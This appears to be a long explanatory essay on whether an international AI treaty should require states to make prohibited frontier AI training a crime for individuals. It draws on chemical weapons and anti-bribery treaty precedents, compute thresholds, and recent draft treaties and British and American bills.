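# Should an AI treaty oblige states to make prohibited AI development a crime for individuals?

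## What would a treaty duty to criminalize involve?

A treaty duty to criminalize requires each state that joins the treaty to make specified conduct a crime in its own law. States have taken on such duties for torture, genocide, bribing foreign officials and financing terrorism, but not for building AI. No treaty in force bans frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Any account of how a duty to criminalize AI development would work therefore has to draw on draft texts, bills and other areas of law.

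Some governments may one day agree to ban or cap certain AI training or research ("prohibited development"). The agreement would bind those governments, but companies build most frontier AI, and their engineers and executives would not be parties to it.

### Why a treaty needs national law behind it

A state that joins a treaty (a state party) owes its obligations to the other state parties, whose governments can protest, retaliate or bring a claim if it breaks them. An engineer living in a state party ordinarily owes the other states nothing. To send that engineer to prison, a prosecutor needs a national criminal law, and the text of a treaty hardly ever serves as one. So governments promise one another in the treaty that each will pass such a law.

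In the United States, a treaty probably cannot create a crime by itself, even though the Constitution counts treaties as part of the "supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains that American courts treat some treaty provisions as self-executing, meaning that judges can apply them directly, and others as non-self-executing, meaning that Congress must generally pass a statute first. Lower courts have suggested that any provision creating criminal liability is non-self-executing, because only Congress can create crimes. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, but *Defining and Punishing Offenses Under Treaties*, by the law professors Cleveland and Dodge (2015), describes the need for a statute as generally accepted. It adds that the United States generally avoids negotiating treaties that place criminal prohibitions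 directly on individuals.

If Congress then does nothing, the United States is still bound under international law and is in breach of the treaty. Whether Congress has a duty to act has been disputed since at least 1796, when Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain and James Madison argued that it was free to deliberate. No court has settled the question. Recent administrations have usually waited to ratify a treaty until Congress has created any new crime it requires. An AI treaty would therefore need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then an ordinary bill passed by both houses, and could fail at either step.

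If a treaty required the United States to make prohibited AI development a crime, Congress could hardly claim that it lacked the power to do so. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty, even on matters the Constitution might otherwise leave to the states. Commentators have questioned the reasoning, but the holding stands. Cleveland and Dodge argue that Congress also has power under the clause that lets it punish "Offences against the Law of Nations", which they read as covering conduct that a treaty requires or authorizes the United States to punish. Free speech and other constitutional limits would still apply, which would matter if the crime covered publishing research.

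In Britain the government makes treaties, but it needs Parliament to create crimes. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister lays a treaty before Parliament, and either House then has 21 sitting days to resolve against ratification. This is a weak check. According to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*, the Commons has never passed such a resolution. The Lords has passed one, against the Rwanda treaty in January 2024, and the government overrode it that April. Parliament has much firmer control over criminal law, because treaties do not automatically become part of UK law. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, took the same approach to unwritten international law in *R v Jones* in 2006. It held that the international crime of aggression was not a crime in English law because Parliament had not made it one. A British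 government could therefore ratify an AI treaty within weeks, but it could not charge anyone with the treaty's crimes until Parliament had made them offences in domestic law.

### The ladder of obligations

Cleveland and Dodge place treaties on a spectrum, from those that prohibit individual conduct directly to those that only allow states to punish it. For AI, it helps to divide the possibilities further, into six increasingly demanding obligations for states parties.

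1. Prohibit the conduct, by whatever means the state chooses. A licensing office refuses permission for any training run above the treaty's limit.
2. Impose effective penalties of any kind. A regulator fines a company 5% of its worldwide revenue for a banned run, and nobody faces a criminal charge.
3. Make the conduct a crime. A court sends the executive who ordered the run to prison.
4. Extend the crime to the state's own nationals abroad, which lawyers call nationality jurisdiction. A British researcher who runs banned training in a country outside the treaty can stand trial on returning to London.
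5. Prosecute or extradite suspects found on the territory. When a foreign laboratory head wanted for a banned run lands in Paris, France must either open a case or hand the suspect to a state that will.
6. Make the conduct an international crime that an international court can try. Judges in The Hague try a laboratory head whose own government refuses to act.

The biggest change is from penalties to crimes. A penalty can be a fine, a lost licence or a bar on buying chips. A regulator can usually impose it on a company, on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and often without showing that anyone meant to break the rule. A serious crime normally requires proof that the accused acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness (the mental element), and in common-law countries the prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Criminalization lets the state imprison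 offenders and gives it stronger search powers. It also gives the state access to extradition, since countries hand over suspects for crimes and generally not for regulatory breaches.

Lawyers also distinguish natural persons (human beings) from legal persons such as companies. A company cannot go to prison, and some legal systems, including Germany's, have traditionally fined companies under administrative law instead of convicting them. An AI treaty could accommodate this by requiring states to make prohibited development a crime for individuals and to set effective penalties, criminal or not, for companies.

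States need separate legislation to prosecute people for conduct abroad. When the United States joined the UN Convention against Torture, it considered its existing law adequate for torture at home. But it had no law for trying a foreigner who had tortured someone abroad and later came to the United States, so Congress passed one. Without similar legislation for AI, a team could avoid prosecution by training a prohibited model in a country outside the treaty and then returning home.

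Governments are preparing to negotiate several of these duties in a treaty on crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, prepared draft articles between 2014 and 2019, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to convene a negotiating conference. The draft would oblige states to refrain from such crimes, to criminalize them, and to prosecute or extradite suspects. The International Commission of Jurists, in *Developing the Crimes Against Humanity Convention* (2026), wants to keep those duties but objects that no treaty body would monitor compliance, and it calls the resulting framework "minimal, and arguably toothless". An AI treaty that required new criminal laws but assigned no one to review them would be open to the same objection.

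The comparison is limited because the ban on crimes against humanity is a peremptory norm, a rule that overrides any ordinary obligation of states. A ban on a training run would rest on the treaty alone, as do the bans on damaging submarine cables and bribing foreign officials that Cleveland and Dodge cite. Such bans bind state parties just as fully, but they do not bind states outside the treaty. This makes the sixth obligation the least likely by a clear margin. The International Criminal Court tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and governments would have to agree that an oversized training run belongs on that list.

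### Who could commit the crime, and by doing what

Drafters would have to decide which of the many people involved in a frontier training run the crime would cover. The chief executive who approves the budget is the simplest case, because that person usually knows what the run is for and can stop it. Managers who schedule the run come next. A researcher may have launched the run, or may have cleaned one batch of data without knowing how large the run would be. Investors are further removed. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing makes funding terrorism an offence in itself, but an investor in a large AI company funds everything the company does, including lawful products. A chip supplier or cloud provider can see how many chips a customer has and perhaps how heavily they are used, but often not what they compute.

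The mental state the crime requires would largely determine who could be prosecuted. If the crime requires knowledge that the training run was prohibited, most junior staff and nearly all investors fall outside it. If recklessness is enough, a cloud provider that ignored plain signs of a banned run could be prosecuted.

A treaty duty to criminalize would concern two separate kinds of conduct, carrying out prohibited training and evading a declaration. A declaration is the report that a developer or state must file about its computing facilities, training runs or models. A company might evade it by leaving out a data center, or by splitting one run across several subsidiaries so that each part looks small. Evasion can be a crime even if the training was legal, just as filing a false tax return is an offence even if the income was earned legally. It may also be easier to prove than prohibited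 training, since the prosecutor can compare the declaration with the facts.

### Training compute and thresholds

Most proposals to limit AI training define the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time they run. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

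For an ordinary language model, an inspector can also estimate the computation used in training from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) on every token (a fragment of a word) of that text. A model with one trillion parameters and 11.5 trillion training tokens again comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations. The inspector can therefore check a developer's account of the model against the machines' logs.

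A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, accept monitoring or not start at all. One treaty could contain several, with a low threshold for declarations and a high one for the ban. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, but the Act does not forbid the training.

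A compute threshold is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Developers can calculate a training run's compute before it begins and so know whether it is lawful, which is especially important in criminal law. Very large runs also require thousands of specialized chips, which few companies make, in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of power, so inspectors can look for the buildings and count the chips. More capable systems have generally used more compute, but this is the weakest reason for a threshold. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a number fixed in a treaty will become outdated. The alternatives are to define prohibited development by capability, for instance as work towards artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people, though each draft or bill defines it differently), or by method, such as letting AI systems improve their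 successors without human direction. These definitions are closer to what people fear, but they do not give engineers a figure to check beforehand.

### The one general AI treaty

The closest thing to an existing model is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024. Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting, published the text with a commentary in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention's central obligation is that each party adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to it. Parties must also provide remedies for human rights violations, set up independent oversight and assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. No article requires penalties,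 criminal or otherwise, so parties can choose whether to jail offenders or only issue guidance.

The convention would cover little frontier training. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

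The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had not entered into force by the middle of 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed that June, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows a single ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which relies chiefly on fines.

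### The arguments in brief

Supporters of a duty to criminalize argue first that prison deters better than fines, because a rich company can pay a fine out of revenue, while a prison sentence falls on the person who made the decision. They also argue that other states are more likely to believe a state's promise if its own prosecutors and courts are responsible for enforcing it. If all state parties criminalized the same conduct, laboratories would have fewer places to move to. The prospect of charges could also give insiders a reason to report violations, if those who come forward are offered reduced punishment or immunity.

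Opponents answer that nobody has yet defined prohibited development precisely enough to jail people for it. Researchers who are unsure what is banned may abandon lawful work, including safety research. Prosecutors could pursue foreigners and political opponents while sparing the country's favored AI company. Fear of prison might lead staff to conceal a breach they would otherwise have reported. A government is also unlikely to prosecute people for banned work that it orders, funds or knowingly shelters.

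## How have earlier treaties required criminal laws, and did states pass and use them?

Governments have made promises of this kind before, in wording that ranges from very loose to quite exact. Four treaties and one UN Security Council resolution cover most of that range. Three of the treaties ban weapons, and the fourth is the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The convention is the closest of the five to a ban on AI training because people usually commit the crime it covers inside companies and for the company's benefit. The table places each text on the ladder of obligations described above.

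| Instrument | Must states make the conduct a crime? | Must the crime cover nationals abroad? | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No, only prohibit and prevent it | Not expressly | 1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes, through "penal legislation" | Yes | 3 and 4 |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | Yes, through "penal sanctions" | Not expressly | 3 |
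| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention (1997) | Yes | Yes, if the state prosecutes its nationals for other crimes abroad | 3 and 4, with part of 5 |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Not expressly | Not expressly | 1, and 2 for export controls |

### The wording of the duties

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each state party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and stockpiling of biological weapons on its territory or under its control. The article does not mention crimes or penalties. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* that the measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system. A government could say that licensing its laboratories is enough, and other governments would have trouble proving otherwise.

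Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is much more specific. Each state party must prohibit people and companies from doing anything that the convention forbids to states, "including enacting penal legislation", and must extend that legislation to acts by its individual nationals anywhere in the world. The convention therefore doesn't need a separate list of banned activities for individuals. An AI treaty could likewise require each government to forbid its companies any training run that the treaty forbids to the government itself.

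The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, took the view in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) that "penal" legislation may carry either criminal or administrative sanctions. On that reading, a state could meet the duty with fines alone, which would lower the obligation from step 3 to step 2. By 1998, some governments had drafted laws with life imprisonment for the worst violations, and some kept administrative sanctions for minor ones. Negotiators who want prison sentences for banned AI training would still be wise to write "criminal offence".

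The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on conduct abroad covers only natural persons. A state must be able to prosecute its own citizen for making nerve agent overseas, but need not be able to prosecute a company that does the same. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, pointed out that neither the biological nor the chemical weapons convention obliges a state to prosecute a foreigner who committed the offence elsewhere and later turned up on its territory. Neither convention deals with extradition either. Their Harvard Sussex draft convention would have required states to prosecute or extradite such people. Sweden has independently given its courts jurisdiction over chemical weapons crimes wherever they happen and whoever commits them.

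The landmine treaty has a shorter clause. Its Article 9 requires "all appropriate legal, administrative and other measures, including the imposition of penal sanctions", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2011) keeps a table of national laws under it. The clause covers prohibited activity by persons, or on territory, under the state's jurisdiction or control. It is debatable whether that includes a citizen working abroad.

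The OECD convention has the most demanding text of the five. Each party must make it a crime for any person to intentionally bribe a foreign official to win or keep business, with penalties comparable to those for bribing its own officials. Parties whose law does not recognize criminal liability for companies may use non-criminal sanctions against them, provided these are effective and dissuasive. A party that refuses to extradite someone because they are its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors. Article 5 also requires, as the weapons treaties do not, that decisions to investigate or prosecute not depend on national economic interest, relations with another state or who the suspect is.

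Treaties bind only the states that join them, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every member of the UN. It requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws which prohibit any non-State actor" from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. The resolution mentions penalties only in its paragraph on export controls, which lets states choose "criminal or civil" ones. It defines a non-State actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it does not cover a scientist in a government weapons program. An AI resolution with the same definition would exempt any laboratory working on government orders. Either the United States or China could also veto such a resolution.

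### How long the laws took

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and a state owed the whole of Article VII from the day it joined. Eighteen months later, 40 of the 119 state parties had told the OPCW about any measures at all. Its staff judged only 26 of the laws they had reviewed comprehensive enough to work, and only 18 covered nationals abroad. The United States had ratified in April 1997 and did not pass its own law until October 1998. (The Supreme Court later read that law narrowly in *Bond v. United States*.)

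The OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) and *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) give later counts.

| Date | State parties | States whose laws covered the key requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 119 | 26 | 22% |
| October 2002 | 145 | 39 | 27% |
| October 2003 | 154 | 51 | 33% |
| October 2005 | 174 | 59 | 34% |
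| 2013 | 189 | 107 | 57% |
| July 2025 | 193 | 130 | 67% |

The OPCW changed its checklist in 2013, so the earlier and later rows are not strictly comparable. The current list, called the "initial measures", includes definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties and the extension to nationals abroad. Even allowing for the change, it took between eight and sixteen years before half of the parties had adequate laws.

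In October 2003 the parties tried to speed up national legislation. The OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) called on every state without the necessary laws to set target dates and have them in place by November 2005. The OPCW's secretariat was to help any state that asked with drafting and to report regularly on progress.

States took up the help eagerly. By October 2005 the secretariat had assisted 107 of them and held visits, courses or workshops in 65. It had commented on a total of 152 draft laws, up from 36 two years earlier. But the number of states with comprehensive laws had risen only from 51 to 59, and the share had hardly changed, partly because another 20 states had joined. When the deadline arrived, the parties adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), which reaffirmed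 the duty that many of them had not met.

The plan probably did more good than the 2005 figures suggest, because most of the drafts were still going through parliaments. It is hard to say how much of the rise to 107 by 2013 was due to the plan. The secretariat could supply expertise and a model text, but it could do little about elections, wars or crowded parliamentary calendars, which its 2005 report listed among the reasons for delay. Twenty years later the OPCW was still citing changes of government, staff turnover and a shortage of legal drafters as obstacles. Some governments also had more urgent priorities.

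Since 2013, about two states a year have completed the full package of laws. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need another three decades. More states have adopted the criminal provisions. By July 2025, 150 states reported full penal sanctions for breaking the convention's basic prohibitions, and 132 reported that their law fully covered nationals abroad. These figures come from the states' own reports. In 2025, 136 states answered the request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the status of the others unchanged. Of the 27 states with no law on record, only nine replied.

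The gaps vary by region. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have complete chemical weapons laws, as do 26 of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states, but only 25 of 52 in Africa do. China, India, Japan and South Korea also have complete laws. On this record, most countries that now host frontier AI developers have passed such a law before. A company looking to relocate would be more interested in countries without complete laws, some of which have money or electricity to offer. Kuwait and Bahrain have only partial laws, as does Iceland, which has cheap power and a data center industry.

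National laws also fall behind when a treaty changes. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention amended Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous chemicals, with effect from June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 states had put the amendment into national law and another 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Some states' laws refer directly to the treaty's list, so an amendment may not require a new bill. Other states copied the list into a statute or regulation, which they then have to revise. A limit on training compute would need revision far more often than a list of chemicals. If each state wrote a FLOP figure into its own criminal code, states could enforce different limits for years.

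The landmine treaty has a broadly similar record after a quarter of a century. In March 2025 its compliance committee wrote to 43 states with outstanding commitments under Article 9, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025). That is about a quarter of the 166 members the Landmine Monitor (2025) counted after two recent accessions. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports in *National Implementation Measures* that some parties say they need no new law because treaties are "self-enacting" in their legal systems. The campaign disagrees, and it has the better argument on crimes, because Article 9 neither defines an offence nor sets a penalty. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit and no organization like the OPCW to press states to pass their laws.

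### Whether prosecutors use the laws

Enforcement is much harder to count or assist than legislation. A government can send its statute to the OPCW in The Hague, where a lawyer can compare it with a checklist and suggest missing provisions. The OPCW's annual overview counts laws but not prosecutions. Enforcement data are better for foreign bribery, because the OECD's Working Group on Bribery collects figures on cases.

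By the end of 2024, the 46 parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). That is about 29 individuals a year since 1999, in countries that account for roughly two-thirds of world exports. The parties had imposed another 201 sanctions through administrative and civil proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 had reported no sanctions of any kind.

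The parties have also imposed fewer criminal sanctions on individuals, about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024, compared with about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021. Much of the increase in sanctions since 2021 came from cases against companies. The OECD connects this with settlements, in which a company typically accepts penalties and the prosecutor defers or drops the charge. Settlements produce penalties where a trial might fail. But a treaty that required prison terms for executives and led instead to negotiated payments by companies would have roughly the same effect as a system of fines.

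Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, scores countries' enforcement against cross-border bribery by their recent investigations, charges and concluded cases. Major cases that end in substantial sanctions count the most, according to Global Trade Review's *Enforcement against cross-border bribery declines further, report finds*. Each score is then judged against the country's share of world exports. In 2018, Transparency International rated seven countries as active enforcers, which together had 27% of world exports. In the next edition, Professional Security reported, only four of 47 countries were active enforcers, with 16.5% of exports. Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) found only two, Switzerland and the United States, with 11.8%.

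The group campaigns for more prosecutions and sets its own category boundaries, and a country's rating may fall simply because one large case has ended. These are reasons to discount the exact numbers, but they do not account for a fall from seven countries to two in four years, especially as the OECD's own figures also show slower enforcement against individuals after 2021.

Prosecutors have ordinary reasons for not bringing these cases, such as evidence spread across several countries and payments routed through subsidiaries and agents. National procedural rules can also block a case that the treaty requires. The National Law Review describes one country where charges against companies lapsed after five years, and where the working group found that many cases had expired as a result. The limit for individuals was 15 years, so in one case individuals faced prosecution after the company no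 longer could.

The most striking change came in the United States, which had one of the best records. On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement to Further American Economic and National Security". The act is the 1977 American law against bribing foreign officials. The order required the attorney general to open no new cases under it for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review existing ones. In March the United States gave the working group an oral update, and other parties expressed concern about what the order meant for the convention, according to an OECD summary record (2025). On 9 June the Justice Department issued new guidelines and resumed enforcement with narrower priorities. It directed prosecutors to concentrate on bribery linked to drug cartels and other criminal organizations, cases that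 had cost identifiable American companies business, threats to national security, and serious misconduct.

The order's title names national economic interest, which Article 5 of the convention bars from influencing investigations and prosecutions. The administration could answer that every government sets priorities for its prosecutors, and the convention does leave national rules on prosecution in place. Congress had not repealed or amended the law, so a survey like the OPCW's, which checks whether the right statute exists, would have found the United States in full compliance throughout the pause.

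The working group had limited means of responding. It evaluates every party, lets no country veto the findings, and publishes all its reports, which is more scrutiny than most treaties provide. But its sanctions are mainly public embarrassment and persistent pressure. At the same March meeting, it noted "with regret" that Denmark was late with its follow-up reports and agreed to invite the Danish ambassador to the next session. This kind of pressure works on a government that is late with its reports, but a government that has decided as a matter of policy to prosecute less can withstand a good deal of it.

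### How well the comparison fits AI

The chemical industry lawfully handles large quantities of toxic substances, although chemical weapons, unlike frontier AI, have hardly any legitimate developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the quantity fits that use. Meselson and Robinson describe this as a "general purpose criterion", worded to catch hostile intent and leave peaceful work alone. The same test would exempt nearly every AI company, because a laboratory that trains a model above the treaty's limit will say, usually sincerely, that it wants to cure diseases or sell software. Supporters of a ban fear the result of the training run whatever the developer's motive.

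An AI treaty would have to forbid something that reputable companies openly want to do. The states that were slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly had nothing against it. They had few drafters and other priorities, so legal assistance was a sensible remedy. The slowest legislature to implement an AI treaty might well be in a country with a large AI industry. The obstacle there would be lobbying, which a model statute from an international secretariat would not overcome. Western countries passed their chemical weapons laws promptly, but we can infer little from that about how they would vote on a law that could imprison the head of their most valuable company.

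Foreign bribery is closer in this respect. The offence makes money for the company, the home country shares in the export earnings, and much of the harm falls on people abroad who cannot vote in the home country. A government might be tempted to go easy on its own AI developers under roughly the same conditions. But a very large training run is much harder to conceal than a bribe, which can be hidden with one false invoice. Only a few companies can afford such a run, so a small, specialized team of prosecutors could watch all of them. With so few companies, though, each case would involve one the government knows well and may depend on.

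An unused law is also not necessarily a failure. Sixteen parties have never sanctioned anyone for foreign bribery, and some of them may have few companies that bribe. Nobody can be sure, because nobody knows how many bribes go undetected. Transparency International roughly accounts for this by adjusting for each country's share of exports. A better check is available for AI, at least for large runs. Inspectors who know how many advanced chips a country has, and how heavily they are used, can estimate whether a banned run was possible there. If it was not, the lack of cases is a good sign. If the chips ran at full load for months and nobody can account for their use, the absence of any investigation would be evidence that the government was not enforcing the law.

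## What have AI treaty drafts and bills proposed so far?

The texts closest to a duty to criminalize AI development come from campaign groups and from legislators outside government. The draft treaties would oblige states to ban or deter dangerous development but let each state choose the type of penalty. Two national bills, one British and one American, provide for long prison sentences, but neither appears to require its government to seek matching criminal laws from other countries.

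### Two draft treaties

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an early draft that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of training compute. It also includes emergency response plans, talks on an international agency to enforce the treaty, protection for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an arms race. These are promises between governments, and the main ones do not include a duty to pass criminal laws. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group that later wrote the British bill.

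The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a fuller draft in November 2025. The draft would restrict the scale of AI training and research that could lead to superintelligence. A web version is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

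Article IX of the draft requires each state party to create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and tells them which research the agreement restricts. The agency must also penalize researchers and organizations that carry out restricted work. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and a "sufficient deterrent", and states must pass or amend statutes where necessary.

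MIRI's article is at step 2 of the ladder, penalties of any kind. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention uses a similar formula, "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but applies it to "criminal penalties", while MIRI's article never uses the word "criminal". The article also assigns punishment to an agency, so its literal wording suggests administrative penalties. Under the same clause, a government could adopt prison terms, or it could adopt modest fines and declare them sufficient, since the article gives no way to measure sufficiency.

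MIRI's draft relies at least as much on watching researchers as on punishing them. The agreement's international agency could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI companies. The number of people involved may be small enough to make this practical. A note to the draft cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to build frontier models. Many more people could contribute usefully to a banned project, so the watch list would be longer.

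Article IX directs its penalties at "domestic" researchers and does not require a state to prosecute its nationals for work abroad. If a British specialist moved to a country outside the agreement and resumed the work there, monitoring might well reveal it, but Britain would have no duty to prosecute.

A note to the web version goes much further, to step 6. It suggests, without imposing any duty, that parties may wish to explore extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to develop artificial superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth".

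Prosecuting AI developers for crimes against humanity would face large legal obstacles. Under the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity is an act such as murder or enslavement that someone knowingly commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A researcher who expects a new system to cure diseases is not knowingly attacking anyone. The court's members would have to amend the statute, and an amendment to its list of crimes takes effect only for the members that accept it. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have never joined the court.

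### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, which a backbencher sponsors without government support. The law firm Pinsent Masons' article *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's definition of the banned system, which is almost word for word the one in ControlAI's draft of May 2026. That draft sets out the offences and penalties in detail.

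The May draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 sections in six parts. Part 2 bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's power to overcome the army, government, intelligence services and police. Part 3 covers steps towards superintelligence. It regulates computing resources and dangerous AI skills, and bans the pursuit of automated AI research. Part 4 covers enforcement, and Part 5 obliges the government to seek a treaty.

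| Conduct | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a banned system | Up to life in prison | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Pursuing automated AI research | Up to life in prison | The same |
| Ignoring prescribed precautions | Fine on a scale that ministers set | The same |
| Concealing information, obstructing inspectors or defying an emergency order | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both | Fine |
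| Failing, as a supplier of computing power, to keep customer records or report suspicions | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |

The formula for the largest company fines matches the one in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023. A company with a worldwide turnover of £40 billion could face a fine of £4 billion, and then up to about £5.5 million for each day it carried on. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet would face a maximum of £18 million, a small part of what a frontier training run costs. Such a laboratory would have more to fear from the clause that requires the court, after a conviction under Part 2, to confiscate the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), datasets, code and hardware, and to have them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence.

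Besides trials, the draft would let inspectors enter premises and test AI systems, and let the Home Secretary order a company to suspend an activity. An emergency order could last up to six months at a time and would not require a breach of the law. These powers are like those on steps 1 and 2, backed by criminal penalties.

Under the draft, anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed it too. British statutes usually extend a company's offence to its directors and managers if they agreed to it, knowingly ignored it or, in some laws, were negligent. The draft does not limit liability to senior staff, so its wording would cover an engineer who cleaned one batch of data for a banned training run.

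To use the defence, the engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might contribute to an offence, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who honestly knew nothing but made no inquiries would fail the last requirement. English courts sometimes soften rules that require the accused to prove something, so the defence might be easier to establish in practice than its wording implies. When sentencing, the court must also consider the offender's role, seniority and any cooperation. Junior staff would probably be technically liable while executives received the long sentences, which leaves much to prosecutors' judgment.

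The draft mistakenly attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to an offence in section 13(7), when the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) only requires the Home Secretary to keep an assessment up to date. Committee scrutiny is meant to catch such mistakes, but if this one remained, a criminal court would have trouble imposing the fine.

The bill's offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organizational work takes place in the United Kingdom. A foreign executive who directs a banned run in a London data center could therefore be guilty, but a British researcher who carries out the same run entirely in another country commits no offence, even after returning home. Britain's nuclear weapons law is stricter. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a British national who helps to develop a nuclear weapon abroad faces life imprisonment. The bill therefore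 reaches step 3 of the ladder but not step 4, although British law already had a model for step 4.

Section 32 obliges the government to seek an international agreement and lists what it should contain, including a ban binding all parties, controls on the steps leading to superintelligence, inspection and enforcement arrangements that give reasonable assurance, and measures to bring other states in. The list does not include a duty to criminalize prohibited development. Negotiators could try to fit one under "enforcement arrangements", but a treaty that relied on fines would also satisfy the section. Britain could then imprison people for life for work that its treaty partners punished with a fine, and British law would not cover researchers who moved to one of those countries.

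The bill is very unlikely to become law in its present form. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers, perhaps one in twenty members of the two Houses, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

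The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, was due on Friday 13 November. Backbench bills low on the list for a Friday usually run out of time, and a single MP's objection is then enough to stop them. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published in a Welsh newspaper on 18 November, announced a different debate, led by the Plaid Cymru MP. If this was the first Commons debate on the subject, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier.

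### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. The 3 September announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and says none of the companies had done much to honor them. The bill would replace those voluntary promises with criminal prohibitions.

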